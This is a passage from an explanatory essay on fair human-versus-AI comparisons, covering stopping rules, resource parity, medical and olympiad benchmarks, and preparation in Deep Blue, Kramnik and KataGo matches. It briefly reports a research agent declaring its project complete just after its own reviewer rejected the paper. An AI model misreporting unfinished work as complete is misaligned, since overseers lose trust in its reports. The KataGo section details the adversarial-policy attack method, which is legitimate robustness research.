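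Pluribus's adjusted lead is significant at 95% in a one-sided test, which checks only whether the program is better. A two-sided interval runs from −0.1 to 9.7 and just includes zero. If the 2015 test was two-sided, the humans' lead over Claudico was about as strong statistically as Pluribus's lead. Yet the Claudico match was reported as a tie and the Pluribus match as a superhuman performance. Sandholm worked on both programs. Polk had told the Los Angeles Times that he doubted the developers would talk of a tie "if the shoe was on the other foot". A one-sided test is acceptable, but the organisers should announce it beforehand and apply the same standard whoever is ahead.

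### Exhibition matches and public ladders

A program can play an exhibition match against a few famous opponents who know they are playing a program, or it can play many strangers who don't know this on a public ladder, which is a ranking system for online games. AlphaStar did both, first in its live game against MaNa and later on the European ladder.

Hiding the machine's identity generally helps the machine. People who know they are playing a program can look for the kinds of mistakes programs make, and on a ladder they rarely meet the same account often enough to learn its habits. Secrecy also helps the evaluator, because opponents play their normal game without getting nervous or showing off. Secret games are therefore suitable for testing how the program would do against ordinary opponents, but not for showing that it has no weakness an expert could find.

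Ladders also provide many more games, but a rating measures a player's strength only relative to others on that ladder. A program near the top rarely plays anyone better, so its rating is weak evidence of how it would do in a match against the world champion.

OpenAI Five's public games in April 2019 numbered in the thousands, as on a ladder, but everyone knew the opponent was a program, as in a match. Its 99.4% win rate has a 95% interval of 99.2% to 99.6%, but that interval assumes independent games, and one team won ten in a row. The win rate is a fair average over everyone who played that week, but it is useless for predicting how the program would do against the team that had learned to beat it. Even after good results on a ladder, a developer who wants to claim superiority over the best players needs a long match against experts who know what they are facing and have had time to study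 it.

### Deciding the rules in advance

A match result can mislead if the organiser chooses when to stop. If a program and a human of equal strength play up to five games, and the organiser stops as soon as the program is ahead, the program will win the match 69% of the time. Results under fixed rules can mislead too. A best-of-three match between equal teams will end in a 2–0 sweep half the time, so a sweep is weak evidence of a large gap in strength.

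Players may also stop before the match is over. Only 11 of DeepStack's 33 opponents completed the 3,000 hands they had agreed to play. Someone who quits after a bad run can't win the chips back, and someone who leaves while ahead keeps a score that may overstate their skill.

The remedy is preregistration, which means publishing the plan before the first game. For a game without draws, the plan might specify that a named version of the program will play 20 games against a named opponent, with no early stopping, and that at least 15 wins will count as evidence that the program is better. Fifteen is the smallest number of wins for which the exact 95% interval for the win rate lies entirely above 50%. A program with a true win rate of 80% has about an 80% chance of winning at least 15 games, so a good program could still fail the test. The plan should also specify whether the developers may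 change the program between games, and commit them to publishing every game, including practice matches against people of similar strength. If they plan to use AIVAT, they should deposit the value function with someone else.

Volz and Naujoks (2020), in *Towards Game-Playing AI Benchmarks via Performance Reporting Standards*, propose a more general standard for programs that play games. A report should describe three things:

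- The problem, including the task, the interface, how the game measures success, and limits such as the maximum response time.
- The program, including its hardware, the computation it used in training and during play, and the human knowledge built into it.
- The performance, including the type of opponent, the number of trials, the variety of maps or levels, how the results were combined, and their statistical significance.

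They also want researchers to state a hypothesis before the study. They think public matches against professionals are impressive but produce very little that anyone can interpret, partly because the winning systems are too expensive for others to test.

The standard would have improved most of the reports on these matches, but Volz and Naujoks designed it mainly for comparing programs with one another. "Humans" is one of its five categories of opponent. It has no entry for how good the humans were, whether they knew they were playing a machine, the stopping rule, or matches that the developers played but never announced.

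## Time, tools, computing power and number of attempts

A match with published rules can still be unfair if one side has far more resources. Resource parity means that both sides get the same amount of a stated resource, such as clock time, money, energy or attempts. Equalising one resource usually leaves the others unequal, and the choice of which one to equalise can determine who wins.

Suppose an engineer and an AI system each try to fix a fault in a large program. The engineer earns $100 an hour, spends four hours on each attempt and succeeds 60% of the time. Her body uses about 0.4 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of energy in that time. Each AI attempt takes one hour, costs $50, uses 2 kWh and succeeds 30% of the time. An automatic test shows whether a fix works, so the AI can keep trying until one does. If its attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 −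 0.7ⁿ.

| What each side gets | Attempts the AI can make | AI's chance | Engineer's chance | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 1 | 30% | 60% | Engineer |
| Four hours | 4 | 76% | 60% | AI |
| $400 | 8 | 94% | 60% | AI |
| 0.4 kWh | None (a fifth of one) | 0% | 60% | Engineer |

The four-hour row assumes a single copy of the AI. Eight copies running in parallel could make 32 attempts in that time and would almost certainly succeed, so a time limit does little to limit what a system can do if its owner can rent more computers. Without the automatic test, someone would have to choose among the proposed fixes, and a random choice would succeed only 30% of the time, however many fixes the AI produced.

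The right unit for comparing the resources used by human experts and AI systems depends on the conclusion being drawn. An employer choosing between an expert and an AI system cares about money. Clock time matters more to a hospital whose computers are down, and the number of attempts matters most if a failed attempt does damage.

### Microsoft's diagnostic study

In 2025 Microsoft tested a system called the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) on 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which selects cases that are difficult and instructive. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the test. A doctor or an AI system began each case with two or three sentences about the patient and could then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model with access to the case file supplied the answers.

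MAI-DxO has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One argues against the leading diagnosis, and another objects to expensive tests. In the most accurate version, several panels work on the case separately and another panel picks the final diagnosis.

| Who diagnosed | Correct | Average cost of visits and tests per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| The model o3 without the panel | 78.6% | $7,850 |
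| MAI-DxO with o3, on a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The physicians saw only the 56 most recent cases, while the AI figures cover all 304. This probably didn't inflate the AI's lead, because the AI tended to do better on those 56. Test spending doesn't explain the gap either. The budget version of the AI spent less on tests than the physicians but scored 60 percentage points higher, and even the best physician got only 41% of cases right.

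Other resources were less equal. The physicians had no time limit, but the researchers asked them to complete as many cases as possible during the study, and they spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. At an assumed $150 an hour, that time cost about $30 per case. Running the AI cost roughly 15 cents a case, so $30 would have paid for about 200 runs.

The most controversial condition was the ban on outside help. Nori and colleagues told the physicians not to use search engines, language models or other online medical sources, mainly because a search might have turned up the cases' published answers and because some search engines show AI-written summaries, so the human score would have partly reflected AI's ability. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), Microsoft's announcement, adds that the physicians worked without colleagues or textbooks, "to enable a fair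 comparison to raw human performance".

The possibility that physicians could find the answers online is a good reason to ban open search, but not ordinary textbooks. The ban was formally even-handed, since MAI-DxO could only ask questions, order tests and diagnose. But it probably put the physicians at a greater disadvantage, because doctors learn to look up rare diseases, while a language model has already been trained on a great deal of medical writing.

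Still, the ban seems to explain only a small part of the gap. In later Microsoft results reported by International Business Times, access to reference materials closed less than a quarter of the gap between the physicians and the AI.

The study supports the claim that MAI-DxO diagnoses difficult published cases far more accurately than individual generalists working from memory. It doesn't show that the system is better than a hospital. All 21 physicians were generalists, who would normally refer many of these patients to a specialist, and Nori and colleagues ask whether the system should be compared with a single physician or a whole team. The study also can't show how often the system would wrongly diagnose a healthy person with a disease, because its cases include no healthy patients. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, complain that the study still became the basis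 for bold claims that the technology is better than human doctors.

A ban on references is harder to defend when it applies only to the people. *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (2025) compared nine clinicians with an AI system on 110 cases of rare disease. Both got the same patient records, but the clinicians could not use references or tools. The AI system included GraphRAG, software that looks up relevant facts in a network of linked information and passes them to the model. If the AI does better under those conditions, readers can't tell whether it reasoned better or benefited from the facts it looked up.

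### Mathematical olympiads and programming finals

At the International Mathematical Olympiad, each student works alone with pen and paper in two 4.5-hour sessions of three problems each. Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 of 42 points on the 2024 problems, a silver-medal result, but experts first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the computation took two to three days. A year later, Gemini Deep Think read the problems in ordinary English and earned a gold-medal score within the students' time limit, as Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*.

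The table compares that entry with four later or simultaneous ones.

| Entry | Result | Time limit | Attempts and selection | Who graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, 2025 olympiad | 35 of 42 | 4.5 hours a session | The model explored several solutions at once and combined them | Olympiad coordinators |
| OpenAI, 2025 olympiad | 35 of 42 | 4.5 hours a session | Number not reported | Three former medallists |
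| RedNote, 2026 olympiad | 42 of 42 | Fixed deadline | Number not reported | Olympiad organisers |
| OpenAI, 2025 ICPC programming final | 12 of 12 problems | 5 hours | Two models wrote programs and one chose which to submit | The contest's automatic tests |
| OpenAI, 2025 AtCoder final | Second place | 10 hours | Number not reported | The contest's automatic scoring |

In *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, OpenAI describes the conditions of its 2025 attempt at the International Mathematical Olympiad as "the same rules as human contestants", with no tools or internet. That is true of the time limit and the tools, but neither OpenAI nor Google published how much computing power it used. The olympiad's graders confirmed that Google's proofs were correct, but didn't review the system that produced them. The olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, said that the organisation couldn't validate how much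 computing power was used or whether people had helped.

In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, the mathematician Emily Riehl raises the related objection that models often use a best-of-*n* strategy, producing *n* solutions and submitting only the best. She compares this to several students working separately and then meeting to choose which solution to hand in.

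The comparison is fair, though choosing is harder here than in the debugging example. The model has no automatic test to check which of its written proofs is correct, so a system that picks the right one has shown mathematical judgement. If an employee picked it, the employee would deserve part of the credit. But even a student with perfect judgement couldn't write out 20 full solutions in 4.5 hours, so the result is much better evidence of what a company's system can produce in that time than of how it compares with one student's reasoning.

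Google also gave its model access to a collection of high-quality solutions and put general hints about olympiad problems in its instructions. Students study similar material beforehand, but they can't take notes into the exam. OpenAI's team told Scientific American that late in development they had let the model run for hours instead of minutes, with surprising gains. The model still produced no answer to the sixth problem.

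The rules for AI entries were clearer in 2026. According to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam and had to submit within a set time. RedNote, a Chinese social media company, said that the rules forbade human intervention and that the olympiad's organisers graded the answers. Its model dots-note-3.0 and a system from Huawei got the full 42 marks, as did only seven of the 666 students. Because they all reached the maximum score, the results can't show whether the AI systems would have beaten those seven students on harder problems.

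*RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) describes dots-note-3.0 as the lightest model in its family, which suggests that it is relatively cheap to run, but does not give a cost. *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents*, by the software company Cline, reports costs for Cline's own test of other models on the 2026 problems. A small Qwen model matched the median student's 16 points for 23 cents, while GLM 5.2 scored 21 for $2.39. These results suggest that a respectable score does not require a huge computing budget.

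Programming contests test submissions automatically, so disputes about grading are rarer. At the 2025 final of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), teams of three students shared one computer for five hours. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems, while the best human team solved 11. OpenAI said its system solved 11 problems on the first submission and the hardest one on the ninth. Students may resubmit too, so this was within the rules, but a team with one computer can't write many programs at the same time.

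Breuer (2025) reports in *Gemini achieved gold-medal performance at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* that Google's entry solved a problem that no university team solved. This result is harder to explain by the number of attempts, because more than 100 teams had the chance to try the problem.

The Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak beat OpenAI's system in the heuristic contest at the 2025 AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo. Competitors spent ten hours improving their programs for a single optimisation problem with no known perfect answer. Dębiak's score was about 9.5% higher than the system's, even though the system could write and test code much faster than he could.

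### Short and long time budgets

Results from RE-Bench, a 2024 benchmark from the evaluation organisation METR, suggested that the time limit could determine whether humans or AI agents (systems that carry out a task in many steps, using tools) score higher. Both attempted the same seven machine-learning engineering problems. Margondai and colleagues, citing Stanford's AI Index, report that the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when each had two hours. With 32 hours, the humans scored twice as high as the agents.

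The hours were totals across separate attempts, and only the best attempt counted. Human attempts lasted eight hours, so the 32-hour figure is for the best of four attempts and doesn't show what one person could do in four working days. The usual explanation is that agents quickly produced something passable and then stopped improving, while people learned from their early failures.

Some newer agents do keep improving with more time. *AIRA_2* (2026) reports that its system for machine-learning competitions rose in percentile rank from 59.9% after three hours to 76.0% after 72, and from 71.7% to 83.1% with a newer model. *AREX-2* (2026) describes an agent that scored 54.4 on coding tasks after one hour and 70.7 after five, while two rival agents stopped improving within three hours.

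Computing power complicates comparisons based on time. The better version of AIRA_2 roughly matched the best earlier agents' 24-hour results in three hours, but it ran on eight processors at once. It therefore used 24 processor-hours, the same as an agent that ran for 24 hours on one processor.

A short time limit can also make an agent look incapable. *AutoDataBench* (2026) asked agents to write tasks of suitable difficulty for another model. The model Kimi K3 scored 0.184 with 45 minutes and 0.541 with 180 minutes. The extra time let it run the other model on its drafts and adjust them, and thinking harder could not have replaced those runs.

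More time doesn't always help. In *ResearchGym* (2026), agents' gains on research tasks typically levelled off after about nine hours, as the agents spent more of their effort on debugging and on repeating similar experiments.

Agents may also leave much of their budget unused. In the two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), both agents spent less than half of their budget for model use. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected the paper. On another benchmark, a person told GPT-5.5 to continue whenever it stopped early. Evaluators should therefore report how much each side was allowed, how much it used, and whether anyone prompted it to continue.

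These newer studies show that RE-Bench's explanation no longer fits every agent. They don't show whether there is still a crossover between agents and people, or where it is now, because none of them gave people the same range of time budgets.

An unequal budget can also favour the humans. Luo, Du and colleagues (2026) ran a data-science competition with 17 challenges, described in *AgentDS Technical Report*. The 29 human teams had ten days, up to 100 submissions per challenge and any AI tools they liked. Three AI agents later attempted the same challenges without human help, with ten minutes per challenge, or less than three hours in total. The agents would have finished 9th, 10th and 11th.

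Luo and colleagues see a substantial gap between AI working alone and people working with AI. The top teams scored higher, but the design can't separate the effect of human expertise from that of having ten days. The agents also benefited from running on a model released after the competition, and from a scoring rule that gave teams zero on any challenge they skipped, which lowered the scores of teams that entered only a few. Giving the agents ten days and 100 submissions would be an obvious next test.

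### Should the humans have AI too?

As more experts use AI in their daily work, forbidding it makes a human baseline less realistic, but allowing it means the baseline no longer measures unaided human performance.

*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) compared people who could use an AI model with the same model working alone. Each of its seven tasks is to build a working AI agent for a business, such as one that checks invoices against contracts. The builder has to question a simulated client to find out what the business needs. Two people attempted each task, with a soft limit of four hours, and could use the coding assistant Claude Code with the model Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 working alone had up to three hours.

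| Task | Human attempts | Human average | AI average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking invoices | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Summarising customer calls | 0.45, 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Reviewing documents for compliance | 0.43, 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Making slides | 0.43, 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Airline customer service | 0.56, 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Answering questions about customer records | 0.51, 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
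| Banking customer service | 0.09, 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

The people scored higher on four tasks and the AI on three. Over all seven, the people averaged 0.58 and the AI 0.54. Each task had only two human attempts, and their scores were often far apart, so a third person could easily have changed who came out ahead on several tasks. The AI averages also include only successful builds, which would favour the AI if any other builds had failed.

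Srivastava and colleagues present the comparison as a response to the shortage of "non-AI baselines", but people using Claude Code aren't a non-AI baseline. Both sides had access to the same model, so the comparison is closer to a measure of what a person adds to Opus 4.8. The people seem to have helped partly by asking better questions. They drew out 83% of the client's requirements, compared with 59% for Opus 4.8 and 65% for the best model tested.

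Comparing a model with experts who can use AI helps a company decide whether to keep a person in the process. It is little help in judging whether the model has reached the level of an unaided professional. Microsoft wanted to make that judgment about doctors, so it barred the physicians from using AI. Otherwise, some of them could have passed the questions to a model much like the one they were competing against, and a tie would have been weak evidence that the model matched unaided doctors.

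Researchers can sometimes get baselines with and without AI from the same people. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians wrote treatment plans for 200 patient scenarios using standard references but no AI. After they submitted each plan, the software showed them an AI recommendation and let them revise their answer. The initial plans are a baseline for doctors with ordinary tools, and the final plans are one for doctors with AI.

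This takes little more work than collecting one baseline, and it avoids the artificial ban on references. But revising also gives doctors a second look at the case, which might improve their plans even without AI. To separate the two effects, the researchers could ask some doctors to reconsider their plans without seeing a recommendation.

A human baseline also goes out of date faster when participants can use AI. The AgentDS teams used the tools of October 2025, and people given newer ones might do much better on the same challenges. Researchers who allow AI should record which model and software each person used, and repeat the human test when the tools change substantially.

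## Preparation, practice and adaptation

Limits on hours, money or attempts cover only what each side uses during the test. The result also depends on what each side learned beforehand and on whether it can keep learning once the test has begun. Three kinds of learning matter here:

- General training makes a player better against anyone. Examples are a chess player's years of tournaments and a program's millions of games against itself.
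- Opponent study is work on one particular opponent, such as searching her past games for openings she handles badly.
- Adaptation is learning during the contest, from one game to the next.

The debaters who practised against the AI that had beaten them were studying their opponent, and MaNa's live win over AlphaStar may have been due to adaptation. Organisers can do little about general training, because no human can practise for 200 years. But they can decide who sees whose games and whether a program may change between games.

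### Deep Blue and Kasparov

Deep Blue first played Kasparov in Philadelphia in February 1996. IBM's team could study published games from Kasparov's whole career. Kasparov had almost nothing to study, because the full machine had never played under tournament conditions, according to *Deep Blue*, a paper by its developers Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001). Only a smaller version had played grandmasters, in three short matches. The score was 2–2 after four games, and then Kasparov won the last two. He may have learned how to play against the machine, though two games are weak evidence.

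Before the rematch in May 1997, the Deep Blue team redesigned the chess chip and increased the number of chips from 216 to 480. Most of the work went into the evaluation function, which scores a position by features such as king safety. It grew from about 6,400 features to more than 8,000. Some of the new features addressed specific problems in the 1996 games against Kasparov, and others came from test games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. Benjamin had beaten a smaller version of Deep Blue 2–0, which helped convince the team to take him on as a consultant.

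Benjamin and three other grandmasters also helped build an opening book, a stored table of about 4,000 positions and the moves to play in them. They prepared most thoroughly for the openings they expected from Kasparov. Before each game, the team chose one of several repertoires based on the state of the match and how earlier games had gone, so the machine's side could adapt too. For positions outside the book, Deep Blue used a summary of 700,000 grandmaster games. Campbell and colleagues report that it gave a bonus to moves chosen by strong players, such as Kasparov.

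Kasparov knew much less about his opponent. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, an account of the rematch, describes "extensive secret preparations" by IBM's team. The smaller version toured the country playing exhibition games, but the public knew very little about the new full machine. Canaan and colleagues recount Kasparov's argument that IBM should have given him Deep Blue's earlier games before the match. Even if the new machine had no tournament games to hand over, IBM could have given him the test games against Benjamin. Kasparov would probably have learned more from those than from the six games he had played against the older machine.

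Campbell and colleagues say that "none of the Kasparov-specific preparation arose in the 1997 match". If so, Deep Blue didn't win by playing moves that the grandmasters had prepared for Kasparov. But the statement comes from their discussion of openings, and the team had prepared for him in other ways. The features added after the 1996 games were part of the machine in every game of the 1997 match. The team had also designed Deep Blue to search some lines of play much more deeply than others, partly because they hoped to play Kasparov and knew his complex attacking style.

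Prepared openings can affect a match even if they are never played. Kasparov avoided many of his usual openings in his 1997 match against Deep Blue. He opened the third game with a quiet pawn move that masters rarely choose, and he lost the deciding sixth game in 19 moves after a mistake in the Caro-Kann Defence, which he seldom played by then. If he chose these openings to avoid the machine's preparation, that preparation helped Deep Blue.

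Deep Blue won the rematch 3.5–2.5. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*, Kasparov demanded another match, but IBM declined and retired the machine. IBM had 15 months to learn from its defeat in the first match, but Kasparov got no such chance after losing the second. He was still ahead by 6.5–5.5 over the two matches, though that total combines results against two quite different machines. The 1997 result shows that Deep Blue could win a short match against a champion who knew little about it, but nobody can say how it would have done after he had studied it.

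### Kramnik and Deep Fritz

In late 2006 the world champion Vladimir Kramnik played a six-game match in Bonn under rules that gave the human much more information. His opponent was Deep Fritz, a commercial program running on a powerful but otherwise ordinary PC. Kramnik got a copy in mid-October, about six weeks before the first game, and could practise against it as much as he liked. During the match, the developers could make limited updates to the opening book but couldn't change anything else. Kramnik could watch the program's display while it was playing from its book.

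He lost 4–2 anyway, with two defeats and four draws. In the second game he overlooked a checkmate in one move, a blunder that had little to do with preparation. If he had drawn that game, the score would have been 3.5–2.5, the same as in Deep Blue's win.

Kramnik had an advance copy of Deep Fritz to practice with, so secrecy doesn't explain his defeat, and the result is better evidence of the machine's strength than Deep Blue's win was. The match doesn't show how much the copy helped him, because the program, the champion and the state of computer chess had all changed since 1997. Deep Fritz examined about 8 million positions a second, compared with an average of 126 million for Deep Blue in its longer searches, but chess software had improved in the nine years between the matches. The version Kramnik faced also had a newer opening book than his practice copy, which may have undermined some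 of his preparation.

### How an amateur learned to beat KataGo

A person can play only so many practice games in six weeks. A computer with the same access can play vastly more, and Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) used this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. Their target was KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat it:

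1. They took a fixed copy of KataGo. They could run its neural network on any position but didn't let the adversary use the network's internal settings.
2. The adversary started with a random network and played against the copy. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not to imitate it.
3. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. A program that trains against itself normally assumes that its opponent would choose moves the way it does.
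4. Training began against early, weak versions of KataGo. Each time the adversary won often enough, it moved on to a stronger version or one that looked further ahead.

A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules used for computer Go. The researchers then blocked KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost its next 1,000 games.

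When the researchers repeated the training against the protected version, the new adversary found a more serious weakness. It led KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounded and captured the whole group. KataGo's estimated chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of the game and often collapsed only one move before the capture.

KataGo is much stronger than the best human players when it examines 4,096 positions per move. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it at that setting. Even when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which takes more than an hour on a high-end home computer, the adversary won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

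The adversary is otherwise a poor player. *Human games*, a page of game records from the project, lists two games in which Tony Wang, a Go novice and one of the researchers, beat it by 65.5 and 36.5 points. So a novice beats the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo would easily beat the novice. An Elo rating gives each player a single number, so it can't represent this cycle.

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack himself. He won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, according to PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI in possibly the most complex board game ever*. Wang and colleagues also report that he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer assistance. He won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional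 virtually certain to beat anyone.

Pelrine also applied the idea to other programs more easily than the adversary did. Without further training, the adversary won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero, another superhuman Go program. Pelrine beat Leela Zero too, and other people have since used the attack against several more programs.

The adversary arguably had an unfair advantage, because it played an enormous number of games against an opponent that never learned from losing. Nobody can do that to a human champion, but if someone could erase a champion's memory after every game and keep trying, they might find a reliable trick against the champion too. We therefore shouldn't conclude that only machines have such weaknesses. KataGo's weakness is still odd for so strong a player, because people can easily teach a novice how to defend against the ring attack.

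### Attempts at repair

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. This worked very well against the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested later versions of KataGo and some defences of their own in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The table combines their results with those of Wang and colleagues.

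| Version of KataGo | Attacker | Positions KataGo examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the repair | Original ring attacker | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | Original ring attacker | 32 | 0% (of 50 games) |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | Retrained attacker | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, with more such training | Retrained attacker | 4,096 | 65% |
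| May 2024, also trained on newer attacks | Retrained attacker | 65,536 | 56% |
| Tseng and colleagues' version, after nine rounds of attack and defence | New attacker | 512 | 81% |

KataGo learned to beat the attackers it had trained against but still lost to the next one. The newer ring attacks look only slightly different to a human and are about as easy to stop as the old ones, but each variation was close to a new problem for KataGo. The last attacker in the table needed less than 5% of the computation used for the KataGo version it beat.

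Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't use a ring. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo examined 512 positions per move.

To test whether the design of KataGo's neural network caused its weakness to the ring attack, researchers trained a professional-level Go program with a different kind of network, called a vision transformer. The ring attack beat that program too. The researchers now suspect that self-play training is the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never learn to judge positions that neither copy would create.

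The repairs made KataGo harder to attack, since Wang and colleagues needed more computation for each gain in win rate against the repaired version than against the original. They think a lot more of this training might eventually make attacks take too much computation to be practical.

### What does "superhuman" mean if a prepared amateur can win?

The disagreement over whether KataGo is superhuman is mostly about whether to judge it by its average or by its worst case. Let *w*(*o*) be a program's win rate against opponent *o*, and *q*(*o*) the share of its games that it plays against that opponent. Then

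average strength = the sum of *q*(*o*) × *w*(*o*) over all opponents

worst case = the lowest *w*(*o*)

Suppose a program plays 1,000 people equally often. It wins 99% of its games against 999 of them but only 5% against one who knows a trick. Its average win rate is 98.9%, but its worst case is 5%. The average also depends on what the opponents know. If 200 of the people learn the trick, it drops to about 80%, although the program hasn't changed.

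David Wu, who first developed KataGo, told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". Adam Gleave, one of the researchers behind the attack, now says "typically superhuman". Both phrases are more accurate than the title of the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, which makes sense only if "superhuman" means able to beat every human, however well prepared.

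A July 2026 match shows how strong KataGo is against people playing ordinary Go. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, started each of three games with a two-stone advantage, worth about 17 points. He had five hours per game plus extra time at the end, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and couldn't calculate during his turns, according to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报 (*韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026).

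Shin lost the first game badly. For the second, he chose an opening with a long standard sequence that settles much of the board early, which left KataGo less room to catch up. He won by 4.5 points. In the deciding game, the two-stone start gave him an estimated 99% chance of winning, and he won by 11.5 points, according to the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞 in *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). That estimate is hard to take literally for a human player, since he had just lost one of two games from the same start. The headline of Edaily's *"AI 흉내보다 내 바둑 뒀다"...카타고 2연승 거둔 '인간 최강' 신진서* (2026) quotes him as saying he played his own Go instead of imitating AI. His recovery is a good example of adaptation, though three games are too few to rule out luck.

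The best player in the world took a two-stone head start against KataGo and won narrowly, while Pelrine, an amateur who knew the ring attack, could give KataGo a nine-stone head start and still win. They faced different versions of KataGo under different time limits, so the results aren't directly comparable, but no plausible difference between the versions would explain a gap that large. Pelrine was exploiting a weakness that ordinary strong play doesn't expose.

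People have worst cases too, as Kramnik's missed checkmate shows, but nobody could make him repeat his blunder on demand. One of Tseng and colleagues' definitions of robustness takes this into account by requiring that an opponent can't make the program commit a losing blunder that a human wouldn't.

Average strength matters most to someone who wants a training partner, but the worst case matters more if the system has to withstand people who are trying to make it fail. The worst case is much harder to measure. A successful attack shows that it is at least that bad, but a failed attack may only mean that the attackers didn't try hard enough. Anyone who claims that a system is robust should therefore report how much computation and expert time went into attacking it, and whether the attackers could practise on the same version.

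### Contamination as advance preparation

The repaired KataGo looked safe as long as evaluators tested it with the attack it had trained on. Contamination has a similar effect on tests of language models, because a contaminated model has already seen test questions in training, often without its developer intending it.

Mingqi Wu and colleagues measured such exposure in 2025. They gave models the first 60% of the text of each problem in MATH-500, a public set of competition problems, and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems, while Llama 3.1 8B did so for 3.8%. The Qwen model reproduced none of the problems in a set published after its release. It also correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of the text alone. This is strong evidence that it had seen many of the problems before, but it doesn't show how much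 lower its score would have been if it hadn't.

Evaluators can estimate how much contamination raises a model's score by writing new questions of the same kind. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote more than 1,000 school maths problems to match a popular public set, and kept them private. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, but the strongest models of the time showed little sign of a drop. So even when contamination is common, it may not explain most of a high score.

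The new questions might simply be harder, and a human baseline can help to check this. If the same people attempt both sets, an estimate of the effect of contamination is

(model's score on old − model's score on new) − (people's score on old − people's score on new)

Suppose a model's score drops from 90% on the old questions to 78% on a new set, while the people's score drops from 80% to 76%. The new set seems to be about 4 points harder, which leaves 8 points that contamination could explain. This estimate assumes that the extra difficulty affects people and models equally and that the people hadn't seen the old questions.

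Unpublished tasks prevent a model from memorising answers, but developers can still prepare for the type of test. A company can train a model on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, or on thousands of similar games of its own, to improve its score on the withheld ones. This is ordinary general training if the claim is that the model plays such games well. It undermines the comparison if the model is claimed to work out an unfamiliar game as quickly as a person can, because the human testers had no such practice. Withheld tasks can also leak once a model has attempted them on its developer's computers, so the organiser needs the developer to agree not to keep them or train on them.

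### Choosing how much each side may prepare

For most tests, people should get some practice with the interface on tasks that don't count towards the score. Otherwise the human baseline partly measures how quickly they learn the interface. Practice on the test tasks themselves is harder to justify unless the model gets something equivalent. Researchers should report how much practice each side had.

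The simplest rule about past play in a match is to give each side the same number of the other's recent games. This would have answered Kasparov's main complaint, but it doesn't make the two sides equally well prepared. A developer's software can search thousands of human games for patterns, while a person may learn little from a few dozen games by a program. Giving the human player the program itself, as in Kramnik's match, helps more, though it still won't reveal every weakness.

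To find out how much opponent study matters, the organiser could have the human play 20 games against a program she has never seen, then 20 more after a month of practising against it. If the program wins 17 of the first 20 games and nine of the second 20, its win rate falls from 85% to 45%. Some of that fall could be luck, but publishing only the first result would mislead anyone who expects the program to face the same opponents for years.

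The program should stay the same throughout such a test, or the two results would describe different opponents. The organiser can check this by recording a digital fingerprint of the program's files before the first game. A frozen program is at a disadvantage against a person who keeps learning, as the team that beat OpenAI Five ten times in a row showed. If the developers would normally update the program every night, the organiser could reasonably let them do so during the match, but the result would then measure the program together with its developers.

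The organiser should also agree on a rematch before the first game, when neither side knows who will want one, and require the developers to keep the winning version available. Deep Blue's retirement made further tests impossible. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo, which had been public since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before their team trained a program to look for them.

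## Choosing the experts and computing the human score

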